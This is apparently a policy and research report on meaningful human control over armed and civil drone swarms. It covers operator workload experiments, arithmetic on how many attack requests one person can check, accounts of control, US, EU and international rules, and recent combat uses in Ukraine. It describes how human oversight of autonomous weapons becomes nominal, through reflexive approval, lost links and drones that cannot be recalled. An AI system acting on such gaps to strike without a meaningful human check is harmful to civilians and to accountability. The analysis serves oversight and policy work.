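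On surveillance and transparency, Longo recommends showing operators when and why autonomy shifts, letting them contest or override the change, and setting clear rules on consent, privacy and data use. Operators need both the data rules, to stop an employer from reusing the data, and a clear display, to know which decisions the swarm is now making.

The right to override is also hard to use, because contesting a change takes attention and the software makes the change when it estimates that the operator has none to spare. It would be better to set the most important limits before the mission, including a list of functions that the software may never take over, however high its workload estimate.

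### More people

The work can also be divided among more people, for example by role, as the second OFFSET team did when it put an engineer in charge of the robots' health. The person directing the swarm then has less to watch but depends on colleagues for some information about it. Adding people also quickly increases the number of pairs who could talk to each other, from one in a team of two to ten in a team of five. At Fort Campbell, talking to teammates was a source of workload.

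Operators can also share the drones. In the simple queueing model, with requests that take 20 seconds on average and two operators who are each busy 80% of the time, a drone waits an average of 80 seconds if each operator has a separate fleet. If either operator can answer any request, the average wait falls to about 36 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. But an operator who has not been following a drone needs longer to understand its situation. Two extra seconds per request would raise the wait to about 76 seconds, and with five extra seconds the queue would keep growing.

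Fixed groups avoid that confusion but can delay urgent work. Chen and colleagues ran a ten-minute trial in a miniature industrial plant, with three operators and eight robots. Seven minutes in, a ground vehicle fighting a fire detected an injured person, but its group couldn't carry out the rescue. A central computer passed the task to another group within two seconds, and planning took about ten more. That group was already fighting another fire, so the rescue didn't start until 70 seconds after the vehicle found the person.

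Most of the delay therefore came from the second group being busy, and very little from communication. The mission rules put casualties first, but the software placed the rescue behind a task that had already begun. An operator who could see both groups might have chosen to leave the fire. Dividing the swarm gave each operator less to supervise but made that option harder to notice.

### An assistant for wildfire drones

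NASA researchers have tried adding a software assistant instead of another person. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The pilots could choose from a small library of "plays", such as sending drones back to base or landing them at once. The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent updates by chat. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and preselected the relevant drones, but the pilot still had to start the play.

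Each pilot flew 15-minute missions with and without the assistant. In some missions one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others visibility fell for all four drones.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to act on the weather, among those who acted | 67 seconds | 34 seconds |
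| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Self-rated situation awareness (maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |

The assistant greatly affected what the pilots did, but the workload and situation awareness they reported after each mission barely changed, and neither difference was significant. Reported workload was low in both conditions. The awareness ratings are particularly unconvincing, because pilots rated themselves about the same even when they flew without the assistant and most of them missed the failing battery. However, nine of the ten pilots strongly agreed that the assistant was useful, and the pilots rated the control station significantly higher with the assistant than without it for providing enough awareness to deal with unplanned events.

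The study provides less evidence about control. All but one of the pilots followed the recommendations, and that pilot had acted before the assistant recommended anything. The researchers had scripted the risk updates to match the real problem, so following the advice was always sensible. Only half of the pilots previewed a play before carrying it out with the assistant's help. If the assistant had recommended landing in the path of the fire, the other half might not have found out until the drones were already descending.

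## When is human control over a swarm meaningful?

Human control over a swarm is meaningful when someone understands what the swarm is about to do well enough to judge it, and can still change it. Most accounts roughly agree on this, but they disagree about who that person has to be, and whether they have to make the judgement just before each attack or can make it hours or even years earlier. Human approval alone isn't enough to make control meaningful. The wildfire pilots who carried out a play without previewing it could have refused, but they didn't know exactly what they were agreeing to.

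### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in response to a defence minister's promise to Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step" and as potentially legal.

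Article 36's *Killer Robots* called on the government to explain what it meant by control, and proposed three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The paper adds that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration, as an armed swarm might well do.

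Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but has very little control.

The same briefing accepted that commanders can have some control over a weapon that picks its own target. Sensor-fused weapons search a set area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and strike the first match. The commander chooses the area's location shortly before launch and the search is brief, so they can find out what else there might match, such as a tractor or a school bus with a hot engine.

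Article 36 (2014) asked states to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement. Article 36 (2016) set out four elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's 2015 version, which Steane and colleagues see as a possible basis for swarm design, also requires proper training.

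In its 2016 paper, Article 36 warns that autonomy could broaden the meaning of "attack". In the law of war, one attack can include several strikes on several objects. If everything a swarm did over a city in one afternoon counted as a single attack, one approval at noon would cover all of it. Article 36 therefore wants humans to make legal judgements at the most local level, and does not want machines to move from one attack to the next without such a judgement.

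### Tracking and tracing

These papers list what control requires, but give less explanation of why meeting those requirements would make anyone responsible for what a machine does. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) took an explanation from the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A person on a powerful drug may not respond to reasons, and a brainwashed person responds to someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the human decision process and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing.

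Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. A run of correct results doesn't prove this. The paper describes an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that attacks hot engines has the same fault, because it could hit ten tanks in a row while responding only to the heat of their engines.

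For human control to be meaningful, a swarm must respond to the commander's reasons for an order as well as to the facts. Suppose a commander orders an attack on a convoy because it carries ammunition, and it turns out to carry refugees. A person or a system has to detect the refugees, and the change of plan has to reach the drones.

The relevant reasons can belong to designers or lawmakers as well as the operator. On this account, a delivery drone that rejects an order to fly over a crowd may be under meaningful human control because it follows a rule that people made. The reasons can also be bad ones. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has control of it and is therefore culpable.

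Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person with adequate understanding. That person may have made the decisive choice much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but could have decided not to drink. Similarly, a commander who launches a swarm knowing that nobody can recall it may be responsible for what it does an hour later.

The tracing condition requires one person to understand both what the system can do and that others may justifiably blame them for what it does. A large organisation can easily fail to meet this requirement. The programmers of a swarm may know that it confuses buses with troop carriers, but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commanders may accept responsibility for the swarm, but overestimate how well it recognises vehicles. Nobody then meets the condition, even though everyone acted in good faith.

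Tracking and tracing apply to the whole system of people, machines and rules, so they don't directly establish whether a particular operator had enough time to judge a particular target.

### Four conditions for the operator

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a test for the individual. They wrote about high-risk AI in general, not weapons, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing. The person in charge of oversight needs:

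- **Causal power**, which is the ability to change what the system does or what effects it has. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access**, which is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. The knowledge doesn't have to be complete.
- **Self-control**, which is the ability to choose an action and follow through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it.
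- **Fitting intentions**, which means wanting to reduce the risk and not, say, just to get through the shift.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and the fourth makes the oversight effective. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

Overload probably reduces an operator's knowledge before it reduces their causal power. A stop button works as well with forty requests as with one, but the operator has less time to find out whether to press it. Sterz and colleagues say that having only a few seconds to react could leave someone without sufficient knowledge, and that time pressure removes causal power only in extreme cases, when the option disappears before the person can use it. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment is consistent with this order, because participants were much less likely to check the video evidence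 when two drones reported events at once.

The other conditions tend to weaken later, as the operator tires or gets used to seeing no errors. The operator's intentions can change too. If every override requires a report, an operator may let doubtful cases through to avoid writing one.

Underload weakens the conditions for control in a different order from overload. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. That person loses self-control first, and then knowledge. Nobody seems to have measured the four conditions separately in swarm operators, so both sequences are inferences.

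### How many targets can one person check?

Suppose forty drones each nominate one target every ten minutes, for a total of four nominations a minute. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, each minute's nominations take three minutes to check. At least three reviewers would have to work without pause to keep up, and one person could properly check only a third of the nominations.

The 45 seconds is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

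| Time per check | Reviewers needed, working without pause | Reviewers needed, each busy at most 70% of the time | Share one person can check, working without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 1 | All |
| 15 seconds | 1 | 2 | All |
| 45 seconds | 3 | 5 | 33% |
| 90 seconds | 6 | 9 | 17% |
| 3 minutes | 12 | 18 | 8% |

In ten seconds, an operator may be able to read a label and press a button, but is unlikely to find out why the software picked this object, who is nearby and how far the blast will reach. Article 36 asked for roughly this information in 2013.

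The system's default determines what happens to requests the operator doesn't have time to check. In an hour, the drones send 240 attack requests and one person can properly check 80. If every attack needs approval, the other 160 wait. If the drones attack unless the operator objects, up to 160 attacks go ahead without a proper check, although the operator is just as busy as under the first rule.

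A longer veto window has limited benefit. With a 30-second window, like the one in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, nobody can finish a 45-second check in time. With a 45-second window, an operator who starts as soon as a request appears can check a third of the requests if they arrive at regular intervals, but only a quarter if they arrive at random. With a ten-minute window, the operator can still check only a third, because capacity has not changed, and the extra time only delays the unchecked attacks.

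The operator could object to every target they hadn't checked, which would make the veto work like an approval requirement again. This would be practical if one command could hold all attacks. But if each objection takes a few seconds, objecting uses up much of the time for checking.

By the same arithmetic, one operator who spends 45 seconds on each check can supervise at most nine such drones without being busy more than 70% of the time. The limit rises to forty if each drone nominates a target only about every 43 minutes.

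Software could instead select the requests that most need a full check, one of the aids Sterz and colleagues list. But like explaining only low-confidence detections, this would probably let high-confidence mistakes through.

### Approving each attack

The strictest position requires a human decision shortly before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute it to Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro, among others. Its advantage is that somebody judges the actual target in its actual surroundings, provided they have time.

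Meaningful human control becomes harder if the drones reassign targets. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms* (2020), a brief based on Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's study, lists swarms that distribute targets among themselves as a possible military use. Drones can decide which of them takes each target by vote or by auction.

Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry by a drone with a small explosive charge. The drone's battery runs low, and the swarm reassigns the attack to another drone, which has a larger charge and will arrive four minutes later. The target is the same, but the blast will reach further, and by then a bus may have stopped beside the lorry.

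If the swarm changes the plan after the operator approves it, the operator's check no longer covers what is about to happen. Each approval would therefore need to specify the weapon and expire after a short time, and the swarm would have to request a new one after any change. If half of the nominated targets were reassigned to another drone once, the forty drones would send six requests a minute instead of four, enough to keep four and a half reviewers busy.

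The swarm would also have to report these changes itself, because people can't easily perceive the local exchanges drones use to reach a collective decision (Verbruggen, 2019, *The Question of Swarms Control*).

If the radio link fails before the operator approves an attack, the drones have to wait or go home, so an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link. If it fails afterwards, the operator can't cancel the attack if an ambulance arrives. An approval that expires after a minute reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. According to Verbruggen, technical and environmental limits rule out reliable communication with every member of a swarm in most situations, so plans have to allow for a lost link even when no enemy is jamming it.

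### Setting limits beforehand

On another view, people can exercise control before launch by limiting the area, the duration, the types of target and the size of the swarm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that no operator has to take part at the moment of attack if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) similarly distinguishes control designed in before an engagement from a "finger on the button" during it.

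Designers of large teams of aircraft have practical reasons to prefer this approach. In the system that *GURU* (2026) describes for a simulated contested setting, the human handles mission intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisation, while the aircraft handle time-critical coordination and movement.

Whether human control is meaningful depends partly on who sets the system's limits and how closely they fit the mission. Verbruggen, drawing on Scharre, compares the Patriot with the naval Aegis system. Aegis commanders write specific rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before the system can fire a missile. Patriot operators choose from several preset modes. The Aegis rules can therefore reflect the commander's intentions, whereas the Patriot modes mostly reflect those of the designers and testers.

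Limits set in advance still work fairly well when a target is reassigned from one drone to another. If they specify the largest permitted charge and the latest time of attack, the drone that takes over a lorry must either meet those limits or leave the lorry alone. A cap on the number of attacks is harder to enforce. Suppose that a swarm may make five attacks, and a loss of radio contact splits it into two groups. If each group keeps its own count, they could make ten attacks between them. Allocating the five attacks to particular drones before launch would be safer.

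Limits also work better than approval when the link to the operator is lost, because each drone can carry its own map boundary and timer. They may then be the only control left. But limits can't respond to a bus that drives into the permitted area. Article 36 points out that a larger area or a longer mission makes events less predictable and so reduces control, at least when the environments are equally complex. A short search over open water may therefore need less supervision than a long one over a town.

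Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control doesn't require someone to be present at the moment of attack, but they argue against Roorda that following a procedure doesn't guarantee that the commander understands the weapon. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. It includes the weapon's range and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, the chance that an enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off at once. Setting limits therefore moves some of the workload from the operator to the commander, who usually has more time but may know less about what the drones will find.

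### Spreading control over design, command and review

Control can also come from many people at different stages. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, describe mechanisms that work before, during and after the use of a weapon. Longo argues that control over a swarm is necessarily shared in this way. In his scheme, engineers are responsible for an interface that shows uncertainty accurately, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, operators for monitoring and intervening, and the organisation for training and procedures.

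Longo writes mainly about disaster response, where this division seems natural. A swarm may search and map by itself, while people decide who to rescue first and how much danger responders should face. He adds that people must be able to contest both the system's actions and its purpose, in a way that can change how it works.

For the reassigned lorry, spreading control means that engineers decide in advance which handovers the software permits, the commander decides whether to use that setting, and reviewers examine the record afterwards. The review could improve the next mission but can't undo a strike. The record may also be missing. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own log, and if the radio link was down, nobody else has a copy.

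The larger danger is that several people share control but none of them has enough. If the engineers rely on the operator to catch mistakes and the operator relies on the engineers' tests, adding more people won't help. Dividing control works only if someone checks that their roles fit together, as the tracing condition requires.

A sensible design would combine these positions. Limits can reduce the number of requests to what the operators can properly check, the operators can then decide whether to approve each remaining attack, and review can show whether the limits were too loose. If the drones still send more requests than the operators can check, the organisation has to slow the swarm down, add reviewers or admit that it isn't approving each attack in any meaningful sense.

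### Is the idea too vague to apply?

Just Security, a website on law and security, warned that without a clear definition the phrase "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Verbruggen found that scholars used it for several things, including whether a human is in or on the loop, when people can intervene, a legal means of keeping humans responsible, and a design principle. Official bodies often use other terms. HCSS's *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025) notes that UN experts on autonomous weapons refer to the quality of "human-machine interaction", while an international declaration on military AI refers to human oversight.

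Even "control" may be the wrong word. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* describes a view from the US debate that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, by reflexively approving whatever it recommended.

Article 36 replied in 2016 to critics of the word "meaningful" that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. It said the word was there to mark a threshold that states still had to negotiate. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of their own conditions on the grounds that the control needed may depend on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough if a person can disregard the ranking.

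Both replies are reasonable, but an engineer couldn't design a system from either. The idea of meaningful human control becomes usable once somebody specifies what the operator has to know before an attack and how long it takes to find out. If an organisation required a check of the target, the people nearby and the blast, and measured that check at 45 seconds, anyone could work out that one operator can't approve the attacks of forty drones. People could still argue about what the check should include, but that would be more useful than arguing about the word "meaningful".

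### Should outcomes count instead?

Other sceptics would judge a swarm by how often it makes mistakes rather than by how much control the human has. Verbruggen cites a proposal by Mary Cummings, one of the researchers behind the waiting-time formula, to certify only systems that have proved better than humans at complex, safety-critical tasks. Sterz and colleagues report that some critics see much the same irony as Bainbridge did in asking fallible humans to supervise such systems.

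Judging control by outcomes can change how an operator should work. To illustrate with invented detection rates, suppose that 12 of the 240 targets nominated in an hour are wrong, and that a 45-second check catches 80% of errors while a 15-second glance catches 40%. In that hour, one operator could check 80 targets, which contain four errors on average, and catch about three. The same operator could glance at all 240 and catch about five. Glancing would stop more bad attacks, but the operator would barely understand each target, so better results can conflict with better understanding.

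*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting people's choices affects their decisions. In the experiment, 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone get into ten critical situations. Each time, six possible actions appeared, and software either left all six available or greyed out some of the unsafe ones, leaving four, two or one. Participants had seven seconds to select an action or reject them all.

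People left with only one action made significantly better decisions over the first nine situations than those with more. They also felt less responsible for an unavoidable crash in the tenth. Reducing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly affect accuracy, although it removed four wrong answers.

The result gives only limited support to the case for judging control by outcomes. In the nine situations that counted towards accuracy, the software always left the right action available, so people with one option only had to agree with it. If the software had been wrong, they could only have rejected its choice, and participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. The experiment still raises a question for anyone who insists on having a human in the loop, because if the software is that good and the human can only agree, the human adds nothing to safety.

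Sterz and colleagues describe a less drastic way to combine people and software, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On certain tasks, this has made joint decisions more accurate. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set up the system, which is hard to ensure when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

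Defenders of human control also doubt that anyone can measure the relevant outcomes. Article 36 argued in *Killer Robots* that the law of war has no fixed point at which expected harm to civilians becomes excessive for a given military gain. Someone has to make a moral judgement, so testers have no agreed right answers to score a machine against. This seems correct about proportionality but less so about identification, since whether a vehicle is a school bus is a question of fact.

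Testing a swarm is difficult because checking each drone doesn't show how the group will behave. Verbruggen adds that engineers test most swarms in simulations or tidy laboratories, and even the later outdoor OFFSET trials used printed markers instead of real targets.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not expect control to guarantee good results, since a commander can have full control and commit a crime. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient, so also requiring the swarm to pass a test of its results would be consistent with their view. The weight given to results should depend on how soon people learn of an error and whether they can repair it. If a mapping swarm misses a street, someone can send it back the same day, so a record of few mistakes is a good reason to supervise it lightly. After a strike on a vehicle, it may take months to establish who was inside, and by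 then the swarm may have attacked many others on the same kind of evidence.

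## What do the rules require, and how much control do fielded swarms leave?

The rules for armed swarms require human judgment but don't limit an operator's workload or how many drones one person may supervise. The clearest numerical limit comes from US civil aviation, where one person may fly only one small drone at a time without special permission. In recent military cases, a person usually chose a target or an area before the drones attacked, but it is often unclear whether that person could still have stopped them.

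### The US military standard

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can differ between weapons and missions. It also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

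Other duties make the standard somewhat more specific. The interface must show trained operators the system's status, which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform. It must also come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testing must give enough confidence that the weapon will stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator.

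How much review a weapon needs depends largely on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. Under the directive's definitions, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people.

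The directive does not clearly require a new senior review when the number of drones per operator changes. It requires one when a modified weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. A force that went from ten drones per operator to a hundred with the same software might therefore avoid a new review, although the directive's testing duties could still apply.

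The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a swarm that only searches, even if another weapon later strikes what the swarm finds.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon's directives website still has the January 2023 text, and no replacement appears to be public.

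The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires systems to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The definition sets no deadline for corrective action, so on a loose reading, a swarm might qualify even if its operator learned of a mistaken strike afterwards and could change only the next mission.

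CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the updated directive should define weapons to include software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, not just the drone that carries the explosive. This would matter for swarms, because the software that allocates targets makes many of the choices an operator is least able to follow, and it can run separately from the drones. The current directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a developer could argue that allocation software falls outside it.

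### The Geneva talks of November 2026

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for particular types of weapon. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to a binding treaty. According to Jurist, an expert group will work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

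Much of the dispute was over wording. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. By Friday night, its supporters were asking only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and it does not mention prohibitions.

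The main positions were:

- Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.
- The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.
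- Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Løvold, who clearly favours a treaty, thinks the consensus requirement gives Russia and the United States a veto over any later move towards binding rules. That seems to describe the procedure correctly, but a non-binding instrument could still influence military practice.

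The mandate sets no requirements for a human supervisor. The nearest thing to a draft standard is the expert group's 2026 report, which Løvold calls heavily watered down. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) says the report's language covers human control before and during a weapon's deployment. He argues that this leaves a gap when jamming cuts the link to a drone, because only what people did before launch can then affect the attack. An operator may have approved a category, such as fuel tanks, without seeing the particular tank the drone selects.

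Despite this gap, a duty to exercise control during deployment could still help if it required the drone to abandon the attack when the link fails. Without that requirement, only the limits set before launch still apply once the link is lost.

### Europe's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to:

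- understand its abilities and limits and monitor it properly, including for signs of malfunction;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. This requirement is modest, since a training slide might raise awareness without giving a busy operator another 30 seconds to look at a picture.

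The article sets no maximum workload and no ratio of systems to people. It can reasonably be read as limiting workload indirectly, because someone with forty alerts waiting can't monitor a system properly, but a regulator would need a test of operator performance to enforce that limit. The Act does specify staffing in one case. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised in a crowd, at least two competent people must usually verify it separately.

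The Act covers only some uses of AI in drones. It doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it excludes an armed swarm built for an army. Article 14 also doesn't apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component of a civil drone under EU aviation law. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Article 14 could apply directly to a civil swarm's other functions, such as sorting casualties by urgency, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by more than a year.

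### US civil aviation and the limit of one

Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for ordinary commercial flights by small drones, a person may not fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. An operator who wants to control several has to apply for a waiver and show that the flights will be safe. Drone light shows operate under such waivers. Delivery companies such as Wing hold air carrier certificates and fly under separate approvals, whose conditions the agency sets case by case.

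The limit of one drone per pilot is easy to enforce, but it doesn't measure workload. It applies equally to a pilot steering a drone by hand around a crane and one watching an automated flight over empty fields. Once the agency grants a waiver, the evidence it accepted about that particular operation matters instead of the limit.

In August 2025 the agency proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The drones would mostly fly themselves while a "flight coordinator" watched and intervened when necessary. Under the simpler of two kinds of approval, a package delivery company could have up to 100 active drones in total, but the proposal did not set a single ratio of drones to coordinators for all operations. Leaving the ratio open is sensible given the Wing evaluation, in which pilots' workload depended more on other air traffic than on the number of their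 own drones. But it means somebody has to show, for each system, how many drones a coordinator can manage in difficult conditions.

| Rule | Limit on workload | Limit on drones per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (US military) | None | None |
| Geneva mandate (international) | None | None |
| Article 14 (EU, mostly civil) | No figure, but the overseer must be able to monitor properly | None |
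| Part 107 (US civil) | None | One, unless the agency grants a waiver |

The strictest numerical limit on drones per operator therefore applies to small civil drones, and the rules for swarms that can kill people set no such limit. Military planners would answer that a fixed ratio makes little sense when one drone may carry a camera and another a bomb. A rule could instead limit how many attacks one person may approve in an hour, but none of these rules does.

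### What the person decided in recent cases

The military cases differ in what a person decided, how late they decided it, and how well outsiders can check the account. Only some involved a swarm.

| Case | Type of evidence | What a person decided | When, relative to impact | Could anyone revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in Maryland, 2026 | Demonstration that a reporter described | Five points on one tank, and when to attack | 200 metres away, probably about ten seconds | Unclear |
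| Ukrainian swarms using Swarmer software | Combat, mostly as the company describes it | The target and whether to engage | Varies, because the drones choose when to attack | Unclear |
| Field near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Combat, partly from the drone maker's account | An area, and the launch | Before launch | Unclear |
| Fuel tanks in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Combat, with forensic analysis of one drone | A type of target | Before launch | No, because the drone had no link to an operator |
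| Swedish test, 2026 | Test of one drone | A map for the drone to use | Before the drone chose its target | Unclear |
| Pentagon trial, June 2026 | Trial, as an official described it | Whether to accept each proposed target | Before the attack could go ahead | Yes, and people rejected some targets |

### Five points and one button

Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson watched the Maryland demonstration on a farm where the US company Auterion tests its drone software. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian-language retelling of the article, describes five small quadcopters rising from a cornfield and forming a V. Their target was a working British Cold War tank. On a hand-held display, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera view and picked five areas of the tank, then lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button.

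The drones then flew the last 200 metres themselves. Each one locked on to its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk charges instead of explosives.

A small quadcopter could plausibly fly at 20 metres per second, covering 200 metres in ten seconds. If a person had climbed out of the tank three seconds after the button press, the operator would have had seven seconds to notice, decide and send an abort command, assuming the system accepted one. The report compares the drones to unstoppable missiles, which suggests that the demonstration didn't include stopping them but doesn't establish that stopping them was impossible.

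The operator still made an important decision quite late in the attack, with the target in view. Under Directive 3000.09, the system would probably count as semi-autonomous in this mode, because a person selected the tank. It would then need no senior review, even though it may be impossible to recall the drones in the last ten seconds. The directive does require AI in weapons to be governable, which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it doesn't specify how late in an attack this has to work.

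The operator's task in the demonstration was also easy, because five drones attacked one large target in an empty field and the operator had only that target to check. A live-fire test in Florida in January 2026 came closer to dividing the operator's attention. Auterion's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), a press release, describes one operator commanding three armed drones that destroyed three separate targets. According to InternetUA, the targets were inflatable tanks, so the operator didn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians in that test either.

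Auterion has since flown two swarms of 11 drones each. At the rates assumed earlier for forty drones, at least two people would be needed to check the targets of these 22.

### Swarms in combat in Ukraine

Company statements are the main source on how much control operators keep in combat. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with its technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, including hundreds in which AI helped to identify the target. A representative of Ukraine's armed forces said they could not comment. These drones operated individually, not in swarms, so the figures provide no evidence about supervising many at once.

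Meier also said that a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing a strike. The technology can already operate without that check. Meier would supply such a system to a customer who asked for it, and considers its use a political decision. The human check is therefore a policy that a commander could change without buying new drones.

True swarms are also in use. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small groups of armed Ukrainian drones that use software from a company called Swarmer to decide among themselves which will attack first and when. Fink and Westlake (2026), who help to develop the software, write in *NATO Drones* that the operator assesses the information from the drones, confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage. They add that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, a total that doesn't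 distinguish strikes from other missions or swarms from single drones.

These accounts are compatible if the operator approves the target and the drones decide the rest. According to Fink and Westlake, software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on location, payload and chances of survival. The operator may therefore approve an attack without knowing the size of the charge or exactly when it will arrive, as in the example of the reassigned lorry.

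Other developers promise a similar division. At a British test of eight drones in April 2026, human pilots stood by, and Janes reports that in a real operation AI would control the swarm while people decided on lethal force. In footage from the US company Scout AI, the human decision comes earlier. As NextGen Defense describes it, the system confirmed its orders from a human, sent out ground vehicles and launched drones to look for the target. One drone then attacked while another watched and produced a report. The order came before the search, so the person who gave it had apparently not yet seen what the drone would hit.

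### Choosing an area instead of a target

People made even fewer decisions in the attack near Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that ten autonomous drones hit a field in eastern Ukraine about two years before the Geneva conference, killing at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

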